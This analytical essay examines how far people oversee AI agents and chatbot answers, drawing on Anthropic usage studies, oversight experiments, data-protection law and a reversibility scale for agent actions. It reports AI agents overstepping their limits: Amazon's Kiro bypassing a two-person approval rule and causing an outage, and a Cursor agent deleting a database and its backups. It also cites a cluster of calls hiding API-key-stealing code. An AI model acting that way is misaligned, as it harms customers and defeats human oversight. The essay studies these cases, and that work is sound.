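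On 14 August, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode an automated classifier allows or blocks each action, and the user sees a prompt only in some cases. An action that only the classifier has checked counts as unattended unless a person is watching, although in Anthropic's experiment the classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. The change also makes the February figures out of date, since users no longer have to opt in to running without approving each action.

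### Being in a position to intervene

In February, Anthropic concluded that oversight requires "being in a position to intervene when it matters", not approving every action. It advised policymakers to focus on whether people can effectively monitor agents and intervene, and not to mandate approval of every action, which it said would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

The results on approval support the advice against mandates. Monitoring is an adequate substitute only if a supervisor can notice a problem, understand it and stop the agent before it is too late to prevent the action's effect.

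Suppose the shop owner asks an agent to move ten years of order records to a new provider and then delete the originals. Copying takes 40 minutes. The agent has chosen the wrong destination, which is visible on the screen from the start. The owner checks every ten minutes and needs two minutes to understand what she sees, so she will stop the agent after 12 minutes at the latest, long before it deletes anything. She approved no individual step, but she could have prevented the loss.

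Suppose the agent emails 4,000 customers to offer them 50% off, when its owner meant 5%. The email leaves in less than a second, so even if she is watching the screen, she cannot notice the mistake and stop the email in time. The email is unattended unless she approved it beforehand. If the mail service held each email for ten minutes, an owner at her desk could catch the error. An owner who checks every ten minutes might still be too late, because she could need up to 12 minutes to notice the error and stop the email.

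Most actions in Claude Code are closer to the email in speed. Anthropic's later study of the product found an average of about ten actions per prompt, or roughly four or five seconds per action in a turn of median length, though this estimate combines an average with a median from another study. At that pace a person can stop the run but can hardly judge each action before it happens. Being able to stop the run is usually enough for code edits, because the developer can undo them. Anthropic noted that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the results before release. It added that the shift from approving to monitoring may be slower or look different where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Anthropic's conclusion therefore rests largely on a product for which monitoring works unusually well.

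A sensible compromise is to let the agent make slow or easily reversed changes while someone watches, and to require approval for instant changes that nobody can undo. Anthropic's advice leans this way, since it still recommends that users themselves review Claude's actions when the actions make high-stakes changes to live systems. Another option is Plan Mode, a Claude Code feature that lets the user edit and approve a whole plan before the agent starts. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people read them. But approval covers only what the plan specifies. An owner who approves "email the affected customers" has not approved the discount or the list of recipients.

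### Too many agents to watch

Supervisors take longer to notice problems when they have more agents to watch. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. An employee who divided her attention equally among six agents and did nothing else could give each one ten minutes an hour. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools that make the agents' work more visible and by monitoring whole pipelines of agents.

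Waiting for approval also slows agents down. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reported that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, pointed out that the staff study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy is important to the business. A waiting agent produces nothing, but it also does no damage. Companies that try to shorten the waits may remove the points at which someone could have refused approval.

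The evidence is thinnest for agents that run with nobody present. The six-to-one ratio leaves out fully autonomous groups of agents, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news account of the study. The article also reports that the combined hours of autonomous and interactive agents first exceeded employees' hours in March 2026. The February study measured turns, approvals and interruptions only in interactive sessions, and the later Claude Code study was also limited to interactive sessions. The use of background agents is spreading beyond AI companies' own staff. In November, Anthropic published *Building always-on agents* (2026), a developers' guide to agents that run indefinitely and decide for themselves when to act.

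None of these sources gives the share of agents' actions that take place with no person watching. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish measurements of how well people oversee their agents and can intervene, and it includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. The proposed measurements would cover agents on each company's own systems, so they would not include the shop's overnight agent.

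### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the more control a user cedes to an agent, the greater the risk to people. They reviewed agent products and research, and considered how rising autonomy affects values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Their five-level scale runs from models whose output has no effect on the program's next step to models that write and run new code. They call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run new code "beyond predefined constraints", and they would rule out developing such agents.

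Mitchell and colleagues favour semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, mainly because an agent free to write its own code could get around the limits people have set for it. At lower levels of autonomy, developers decide which functions exist and can, for example, block all communication with outsiders. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that actions which seem safe individually may combine to cause harm.

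Their best-known example comes from 1980, when computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by checking the warning systems against each other. The example strongly supports keeping a person between a machine's conclusion and an irreversible act, but it is weaker support for approving every step. The crews needed time, a second source of information and the authority not to launch, and they could have all three without confirming every sensor reading.

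The paper surveys values and possible harms but gives no accident rates for agents at different levels of autonomy. Risk also doesn't always rise with autonomy across different agents. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs continuously without supervision but can use only a calculator, and it seems unlikely to do much damage. Mitchell and colleagues could fairly reply that, for an agent with the same tools and task, removing the person who can stop it usually adds risk. Feng and colleagues largely agree. They think the risks of observer-level agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, except in closed environments and for tasks in which human involvement would introduce errors.

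How much protection a semi-autonomous arrangement provides in practice remains in dispute. Feng and colleagues observe that if a simple approval is all that keeps an agent from earning money on its own, the agent is about as risky as one that needs no approval. The experiment with the paid testers suggests that this may be true of many routine approval prompts. Mitchell and colleagues' position is stronger when an action is instant and irreversible, since monitoring cannot stop or reverse it. Anthropic's position is more persuasive for a long series of edits that a developer can undo.

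### Why the label cannot settle the matter

The directive label is somewhat related to supervision. An agent designed to work while someone watches needs few messages from its user, so wider use of such agents would probably raise the share of conversations labeled directive. But inferring from the label whether someone was supervising is much less reliable, because a person can supervise an agent without writing to it. Clicking "approve" forty times or watching a run in silence adds no new instruction.

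The shop owner writes a single instruction to move the order records, and the conversation is directive. She could then approve each step, look in every ten minutes, check the result the next day or forget about it, and the words in the transcript could be the same in all four cases. If she schedules the job to run every night, her one instruction may set off hundreds of runs that no one sees.

The owner could instead spend an hour refining the discount email with the agent, which would make the conversation task iteration, but leave auto-approve on. When she writes "Good, that's the one", meaning only that she likes the subject line, the agent takes this as permission to send the email to all 4,000 customers.

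## Does a person who reads and applies the answer count as a reviewer?

The discount email went out because the agent had permission to send it. In an ordinary chat window, the same words would have stayed on the screen until the shop owner copied them somewhere, and people who defend directive chats usually rely on that step. *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*, a PYMNTS trade-press article on the January 2026 edition of the Economic Index, makes this defence in its title. The defence is enough to show that the AI system didn't act, but people who use it usually also mean that a person looked at the answer before it had any effect. The index can't establish that, because its transcripts end with the chat.

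### One shortlist, used in three ways

Suppose the shop owner needs a bookkeeper and has received 40 applications. She pastes them into a chat window and writes, "Pick the five best people to interview." The system returns five names with a one-sentence explanation for each, and she closes the window. The conversation is directive on any reading of the definition.

She may then go through the applications herself, notice that the system passed over a woman who listed ten years of experience on the last page, and swap two of the names. In that case she has checked the answer and used her power to reject it.

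On a busier day she invites the five and sends the other 35 a polite refusal, all within ten minutes. She could reject the answer, but she applies it without reading it.

Or she has the time and authority to reject the list and reads it carefully, but can't tell whether it is any good because half the applicants hold accounting qualifications she has never heard of.

The transcript is identical in all three cases. Reading the answer can also involve different amounts of work, because checking the five names is much quicker than checking whether they are the right five. If each application runs to 800 words and she reads 250 words a minute, the five take her 16 minutes and all 40 take a little over two hours. Anyone the system wrongly passed over is among the other 35, so checking only the five won't find them. The same problem arises whenever an answer is a selection or a summary, because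 reading it doesn't reveal what the system left out.

Many people who use an AI's answers probably can't judge them, and some build things with those answers. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews that the company's economists conducted at 58 businesses that use Claude. Huxiu's account of the study, *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), describes quality-control staff at a chemical plant who had never programmed but built software that monitors filtration rates, and who learned from Claude that the language they were using was called Python.

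These staff could not have reviewed the code, but they could probably review its output, because they know what a normal filtration rate looks like and would query an absurd one. Similarly, in Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code sessions, success depended on how well people understood the problem they wanted to solve, not on whether they had trained as programmers.

That arrangement fails when the result looks right but the method is unsafe. A security engineer at Anthropic described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind a talented but inexperienced colleague might propose, and only someone with experience would have seen the problem. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, told Axios that the value of a research overview by Claude depends on the reader's expertise in evaluating it. He also said that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex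 tasks people give it. Presumably, those are also the tasks the fewest users can evaluate, so their review is likely to be weakest where errors are most frequent. Law firms in the interview study have responded by having junior lawyers go through AI first drafts with senior ones, so that the juniors develop the judgement they would once have gained by drafting.

### How much people check

Direct evidence is scarce, since most checking leaves no trace in a transcript. The largest attempt to measure it looks at what users type. Anthropic (2026), in *The AI Fluency Index*, used Claude models to look for 11 behaviours in 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January. About one conversation in eight produced an artifact, which here means code, a document, an interactive tool or something similar. (The June edition of the Economic Index uses the word more broadly and includes explanations.)

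When users asked for an artifact, they gave fuller instructions than users in other conversations. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they questioned the result less, and were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask the model to explain its reasoning.

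People are most likely to put these outputs to use, so the drop in checking is worrying if it is real. Anthropic suggests that finished-looking work may discourage questions, or that appearance may matter more than factual precision in these tasks. It also suggests that users may test the code or show the draft to a colleague, where the researchers can't see them. If most of the missing checks happen this way, checking may not have dropped.

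The same data contain a much larger difference. In 85.7% of the conversations, users built on earlier exchanges instead of accepting the first response, and in these they were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning. This doesn't establish that directive users check least, because the researchers included only conversations with several exchanges, which leaves out chats where a user asks once and leaves. Part of the difference also arises because someone who leaves after one answer has no occasion to type an objection. The shop owner who spent two hours on the applications and the one who spent ten minutes on refusals would both have typed nothing more.

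Asking people what they do avoids this problem but relies on their word. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their daily work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. They seem to have interpreted the phrase differently, with some taking it to mean no verification and others only light oversight.

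In the interviews, these engineers said they kept checking manageable by handing over tasks whose results they could verify quickly, or whose quality didn't matter much, such as code they meant to throw away. One praised Claude for any task where validating the work takes little effort compared with creating it. Many also said their trust had grown. One compared this to using Google Maps, at first only on unfamiliar routes and now on their daily commute, where they assume it has considered all the options.

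The survey is good evidence that heavy users don't necessarily apply answers without reading them. But the respondents were skilled people at the company that makes the tool, working on code they could test, and they described models that are now more than a year old. Some already worried about becoming less able to supervise Claude's work.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, reports experiments on whether people catch a chatbot's errors. The researchers gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot, which had secretly been set to give wrong answers to some puzzles. In the first of three experiments, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Participants who consulted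 it followed its wrong answers about four times in five. Paying them for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved their scores but didn't remove the effect.

Most of these people could have found the mistake with a minute's thought, so they resemble the owner who sends the refusals unread. They may have been less careful than they would be at work, because little depended on the answer. In a smaller trial with more serious material, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course in using AI, six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the group with error-free advice. The size of the gap is uncertain with only 44 participants, but it is hard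 to argue that the physicians lacked the competence to judge the advice.

The clearest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from users who later expressed regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025 to find cases in which relying on the AI led people to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions at odds with their own values. The actions included sending messages that Claude had drafted, which users then regretted with phrases like "it wasn't me". Signs of actions at odds with users' values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in the sample.

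The researchers think this rate is probably a lower bound, since many people who regret a message never return to the chat to mention it. It also covers only messages that people regretted, so it omits those sent unread without bad results. Still, if there were a hundred million conversations a day, as Sharma and colleagues assume for illustration, the rate would mean about 18,000 cases daily.

In one group of conversations in the study, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner, and Claude wrote complete messages, including the emojis and the hour to send them. The users appear to have sent these with little or no change before returning for the next one. These conversations ran to 50 or 100 exchanges or more, too many to count as minimal interaction, so some of the strongest evidence of unread use probably lies outside the directive share. Users also did not object at the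 time. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

At work, the person who receives AI-written text sometimes has to check it, rather than the person who requested it. Huxiu reports that heavy users at some of the interviewed companies sent colleagues seven pages of AI-written instructions, or had Claude email the whole staff, until one colleague announced in a group chat that they wouldn't read the AI emails. At another company, the chief investment officer discovered that an AI-made financial forecast rested on outdated assumptions. A competent person did eventually review that forecast, but not the person who had requested it.

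### More output than anyone can read

Even a conscientious reader has limited time. In Anthropic's October 2026 staff study, the ratio of agent hours to employee hours was six to one. How alarming that ratio should seem depends on how the researchers calculated it.

According to a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, the researchers counted sessions that employees had started themselves, including the time of sub-agents (helpers that an agent launches for parts of a job) but leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. They estimated employees' hours by multiplying the number of staff by a 40-hour week, so if people at Anthropic work longer than that, the true ratio is lower. Six agent hours could also come from one session with several sub-agents rather than six separate jobs. The ratio in the research organisation was 19 to one.

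Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long the staff would need to read what their agents write. They converted the output of interactive sessions into words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about failures in complex systems, listed the results by department.

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
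|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

A week has 168 hours, so no engineer at the company can read everything. At the assumed speed, a person would read more than six million words in 424 hours.

Someone may still be checking the engineers' work. Much of the output is code and intermediate text, and a test can run a thousand lines in seconds. A competent reviewer reads only the part that matters, so the estimate is an upper limit on the reading that review requires. I would take the legal department's 26 hours more seriously than the engineers' 424, because there is no automatic test for whether a contract clause protects the company. Someone has to read it, more slowly than 250 words a minute.

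The same study compared code written by agents with code the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. It found no difference in how often people later deleted or reverted the code, which suggests that limited reading hasn't led to a large increase in bad code at the company. But this measure misses faults that nobody noticed, and engineers decide which jobs to give the agents, so the two sets of code may not be directly comparable.

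The study's 80% figure is the share of elapsed time in Claude sessions that agents spend waiting on people, according to both the text of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article and the PyTorchKR summary. A summary line on the article wrongly calls it a share of delays. Hochstein's remark that the agents spend more time waiting than working also fits a share of time. In an hour-long session, then, the agent works for about 12 minutes and waits for about 48.

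The agent's wait for a response can look like oversight even when nobody is reviewing its work. During those 48 minutes, the person may be reading that work, but may equally be in a meeting or answering another agent. One Anthropic engineer complained that the agents don't signal which requests are urgent, and compared them to children who use the same tone to ask for help with a juice box as with a bleeding finger. A person in that position has to ration their attention without knowing which requests need it.

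The share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to organising agents rose from an estimated 10% to 22%, according to a classifier run on 2,000 one-line chat summaries. This work includes having one agent review another's output. Such a review may catch many errors, perhaps more than a tired employee would, but it doesn't supply the human who is supposed to read the answer before it takes effect.

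### What data-protection law counts as human involvement

Lawyers dealt with this question in credit scoring and job applications before it came up for chatbots. Since May 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, but in most of these cases it must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

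Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and an organisation can't avoid it just by having an employee click a button at the end. Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection regulators revised in February 2018, fabricated human involvement doesn't count. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be more than "a token gesture", and the person who carries it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

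In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to close the accounts of several drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court held that Uber hadn't shown that this review was much more than symbolic.

The EU Court of Justice took a different approach in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is poor. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

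The judges worried that applicants would be left without protection. If only the bank counted as making the decision, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score was produced. The judges looked at how much the score affected the outcome, and the presence of a bank employee at the end of the process didn't change that. Bank staff might read every score attentively and still draw strongly on it.

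The United Kingdom rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers may issue regulations specifying cases that do or don't count as meaningful involvement. The Act now also lets organisations make most solely automated decisions if they provide safeguards, such as a way to obtain human intervention, but stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

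California's conditions are the most specific. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions, such as hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when a technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To fall outside them, a business must involve a person who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

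The European wording may change, because the European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 in November 2025. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to it. The proposal deals more with when organisations may automate a decision than with what counts as human involvement.

We can now apply each test to the shop owner's shortlist. The California rules cover larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data, so they would normally not apply to a small shop, but their conditions are still useful.

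| Test | She reads all 40 applications and swaps two names | She sends the refusals unread | She reads the list but can't judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulators' guidelines | Human involvement | Solely automated | Probably solely automated, since she has authority without competence |
| SCHUFA ruling, by analogy | Probably her decision, as she also relied on her own reading | She draws strongly on the list | She draws strongly on the list |
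| UK Act | Meaningful | Not meaningful | Open to argument |
| California conditions | She meets them | She fails on review | She fails on interpreting the output |

The SCHUFA row is an analogy because that case concerned a score one company sold to another, whereas the shop owner used a general-purpose tool herself. Still, four bodies of rule-makers and judges, working with different texts, would all refuse to treat the ten-minute version as a human decision. All but the British would probably say the same of the owner who did her best with unfamiliar qualifications. Her effort leaves the applicants no better off, though the result may seem harsh.

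These rules would also apply to an owner who looked only at the five names. Under the guidelines and the California conditions, a reviewer should consider the other relevant information, which for a shortlist means the applications the system left out.

These laws don't cover most directive chats. Article 22 doesn't apply to a birthday poem, a spreadsheet formula or a wrong answer about a medicine dose that the user takes herself, because nobody has made a decision about another identifiable person. The laws are a model for deciding whether human involvement is real, but they don't show how often it is.

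### Whose act is it?

If the owner sends the 35 refusals unread, one can argue that the AI system rejected these people and she only delivered the message, which would make the refusals unattended in substance, whatever the software's settings. If the system had listed five other names, she would have invited those people instead, so her presence did not affect who got an interview. Regulators reason in the same way when they disregard a person who had no actual influence on the result. The experiments with planted errors add some support, since many participants changed their answers when the researchers changed the advice.

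The opposing argument is that the refusals are fully her own act. She chose to consult a chatbot, chose not to read the applications and pressed "send". Sending the replies by hand also limited the damage a mistake could do. Someone who needs two minutes to paste and send a reply can send 240 in an eight-hour day, while the agent with the wrong discount reached 4,000 customers in under a second. At two minutes a reply, she may recognise a name and hesitate. She also answers for the outcome. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination can complain about her, which gives her a motive to check that the software doesn't have.

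I find the point about liability weaker than it first appears. Under the GDPR, the owner is responsible for the decision whether or not anyone reviewed it, and she has more duties if it is found to be solely automated. Liability determines who pays afterwards. It gives her a reason to check the answer, but it doesn't show that she did. In the puzzle experiments, people who earned money for correct answers followed the faulty chatbot less readily but didn't stop following it.

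The argument from pace is better. It holds for one person making one decision, and it is the main reason to consider a chat window safer than an agent with auto-approve. It is less convincing when many people ask the same model the same kind of question. If the model tends to overlook experience that applicants list on the last page, thousands of employers may pass over the same sort of applicant in the same week. Each works at human speed, but none can see the pattern.

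People have also long acted on advice they haven't read. When a client signs an unread contract that a solicitor drafted, the signature is still the client's. This comparison supports treating the refusals as the owner's act, but it doesn't make her a reviewer. The client can reasonably skip reading the contract because a qualified person wrote it and can be sued for negligence. With the chatbot, the user's own reading is often the only safeguard.

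The owner's refusals shouldn't count as unattended actions by the AI system, because the system only produced text that she was free to ignore. If using text without checking it were enough to make the text an action, the count would also have to include every recipe that someone follows without thinking, and nobody could observe most of these cases. But anyone who excludes the refusals can't then cite the owner as evidence of oversight. She sent the refusals without anyone reviewing the decision, and a mistake in the shortlist was almost as likely to affect the applicants as if the system had sent the emails itself.

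A person who isn't free to ignore the text doesn't count as a reviewer. Suppose the shop hires a clerk to paste the system's replies into emails, with a target of one every thirty seconds and no permission to change the wording. The clerk does by hand what the sending step did in the shop's automatic program, so the clerk is part of the system, which acts whenever a customer writes.

Many arrangements fall between this clerk and the careless owner, and a job description won't always show which one applies. A clerk may be officially allowed to rewrite replies but have too much work to do so. If the shop cut the time for each reply from five minutes to thirty seconds, the clerk would stop reviewing replies and only relay them, but the transcripts would look the same as before.

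## Was the effect serious or impossible to undo?

The clerk who pastes a reply every thirty seconds will eventually paste a wrong one. If it gives the wrong opening hours, the shop has to apologize. If it assures a customer with a nut allergy that a chocolate bar is safe, she may end up in hospital. In both cases the system acted and nobody had a real chance to stop it, but only the reply about the allergy is consequential.

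The third test covers both loss and irreversibility. Some serious losses are easy to reverse and some permanent effects hurt nobody, so it helps to estimate seriousness and permanence separately.

### Loss and permanence

In 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the case in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a study of 695 documented failures. The outage was reversible, but it was serious for customers, who had never dealt with the agent. By contrast, sending a thank-you email that misspells the customer's name is irreversible but harms nobody.

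Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a scale for how far an agent's actions can be undone. They keep it separate from severity because a mistake can do serious harm even if someone eventually corrects it.

For any action, we can ask how much harm a mistake would do before someone corrected it, and how much of that harm would remain afterwards. Suppose a shop's agent pays a supplier £4,800 on an invoice for £480. The shop is short of £4,320 until the supplier returns it. If that takes three weeks, the remaining harm may be an overdraft fee. If the shop misses its payroll in the meantime, the payment was consequential even though the supplier returned all the money.

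*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that permanence matters more in a long task, because one irreversible step limits the corrections that are still possible. If an agent cancels an order with a supplier at step two of ten and discovers at step five that the shop needed the goods, every later step has to work around the cancellation.

### What undoing an action requires

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever acted must already be able to restore that state without help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition and still fail the others, since it may list every change without letting anyone reverse them.

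Backups supply the record only if the mistake doesn't destroy them too. In April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, as Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. According to the newsletter Next Gen Operator, a single call to the hosting provider deleted both the live database and the backups stored with it, and the company, PocketOS, had to restore from a three-month-old copy. Even a sound backup doesn't include later changes. If the shop copies its orders at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes them at 5 p.m., the shop loses fifteen hours of orders.

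Some ways of undoing an action also disappear with time. A sender may be able to recall a bulk email within seconds or minutes, but not after delivery, according to *The Write Side of the Agent* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co. Companies typically take days, not minutes, to notice an agent's bad change, according to the same post. If that is roughly right, a company that keeps each backup for only 48 hours will often discover a mistake after deleting the last good copy.

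Restoring an earlier state exactly can erase work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a small text file, then changed a different paragraph, as a colleague might, and tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. Putting back the saved copy restored the original text but erased the colleague's paragraph in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file as it was for a person to sort out. In a similar database test, removing a table the agent had created left the database looking exactly as it had before the agent acted, but also deleted a row somebody had added since.

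These tests were small and artificial, and were chosen to check particular claims about recovery, so they don't measure how often an undo fails in real companies. They still show that an undo command is weak evidence that an action is reversible.

### Five actions graded

The scale has five classes. R0 actions change nothing. R1 actions are restorable under the three conditions. R2 actions are compensable, meaning a known further step leads to a state the owner accepts, at a limited cost the owner can know in advance. R3 actions are hard to recover from because recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. R4 actions are irreversible, including any deliberate disclosure to outsiders, since deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. Waghmare and Sufi suggest letting an agent take R0 and R1 actions alone, asking a person about R2 and R3 actions unless an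 agreed budget covers an R2 action, and never letting an agent take an R4 action on its own authority.

Applied to five common actions, the scale gives these grades. The last column covers seriousness, which the scale leaves out.

| Action | Usual grade | What would change the grade | Loss if the action is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a draft | R1, if the program keeps earlier versions | R4 if no earlier version survives | Usually some rewriting |
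| Changing code on a branch | R1 | R3 or R4 if the code goes live and damages data | Little until the code goes live |
| Sending an email | R4 | R1 if the mail service holds the message and the sender cancels it in time | Anything from nothing to a lawsuit |
| Paying an invoice | R2, if a known supplier will refund it | R3 if the bank has to recover the money, R4 if a fraudster has already spent it | The amount, plus the cost of being without it |
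| Deleting live data | R4 without a separate backup | R3 if a person can restore a recent copy that the agent can't reach | Often severe, and greater the more people depend on the data |

A branch is a separate line of versions that programmers use to keep unfinished changes away from the main code. Git, the most common tool for this, keeps the earlier versions, so undoing a change is normally easy. But Waghmare and Sufi found exceptions. The documented way of undoing a saved change lost the record of a merge in progress. If a colleague had saved a later change, the usual command removed that change from the branch instead of the agent's. On a branch that only the agent uses, neither problem is likely to take more than a few minutes to fix.

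The invoice is the hardest to grade because a refund is a new action that can itself fail, as tianpan.co's *The Undo Button Your Agent Assumes Exists* (2026) notes. The supplier may dispute the amount or have gone out of business, so the same payment instruction can be R2 one day and R4 a few days later.

People may also disagree about where an action belongs on the scale. Sufi reviewed a sample of the draft grades that the pair had given to 536 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were stricter. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, which a tool's name doesn't show.

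Edits to drafts and branches rarely count as consequential under the third test. An email counts if its content could hurt someone, and a payment counts if the payer would miss the money. Deleting live data almost always counts, even with a backup, because people who need the data can't use it until somebody restores it.

### Nearly a million tool calls

The other half of the February 2026 study that tracked supervision in Claude Code is the largest attempt to measure how serious and reversible the effects of actions are in real use. It examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by API customers, who build their own agents on Claude. The researchers analysed each call individually, along with the instructions and conversation that preceded it.

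A Claude model scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent seems to be following explicit human instructions, and a high one means that it seems to be operating independently. Anthropic left the scores in between to the model's general judgement, without fixed criteria, so they are better for comparing actions than for judging any single one. The researchers then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each.

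| Cluster | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals API keys inside an ordinary-looking feature | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
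| Routine checks that a system is running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Risk and autonomy differ here. Agents worked most independently on some of the dullest jobs, and an agent that moved chemicals under close instruction scored far higher for risk than one that sent reminders by itself. Retrieving a medical record isn't strictly an action, but showing it to the wrong person could do serious, permanent harm.

The averages can hide rare dangers. If 99 calls in a cluster score 1 and one scores 10, the cluster averages 1.09 and looks harmless. The low score for cryptocurrency trading may reflect small sums or practice trades, since Anthropic couldn't tell whether any trades went through.

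Four findings bear on the second and third tests:

- 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, or about 8,000 calls in the sample.
- A human appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws.

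Anthropic read these results as reassuring on the whole because most agent actions are low-risk and reversible, and people are usually involved. The researchers added that averages can hide the riskiest uses. They said the gap between simple and complex tasks arises because approving every step is difficult when there are many, and because experienced users may bring harder tasks and also give agents more freedom.

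The 80% figure does not measure supervision, though it is easy to misread that way. A restriction that stops an agent from reaching the payment system is a useful safeguard, but it works even when nobody is present.

The figures for human involvement are also too high. When the researchers checked the model's judgements by hand, it was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes found one who wasn't there. A transcript may contain a person's words even though that person isn't steering the agent, for example when an agent checks forum posts for abuse. So 73% is an upper limit, and the model could detect nobody involved in at least a third of calls on the most complex tasks. The figures may also miss people who review the agent's work for a customer where Anthropic can't see them.

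"Irreversible" is the least certain category. The main text gives only one example, sending an email to a customer, and the precise definitions are in an appendix. The example agrees with Waghmare and Sufi, who would grade the email R4, but it doesn't show how to classify a payment that the supplier might refund or a deletion that a backup might reverse. A model reading one tool call often can't know whether a backup exists, so it may count a recoverable deletion as irreversible or overlook a permanent one because it assumes there is a backup.

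The example also shows that the 0.8% isn't a count of serious actions. An agent can't unsend an emailed meeting reminder, but reminders scored only 1.7 for risk. Some serious actions, such as deploying a bad fix to a live website, may be reversible and so fall outside the 0.8%.

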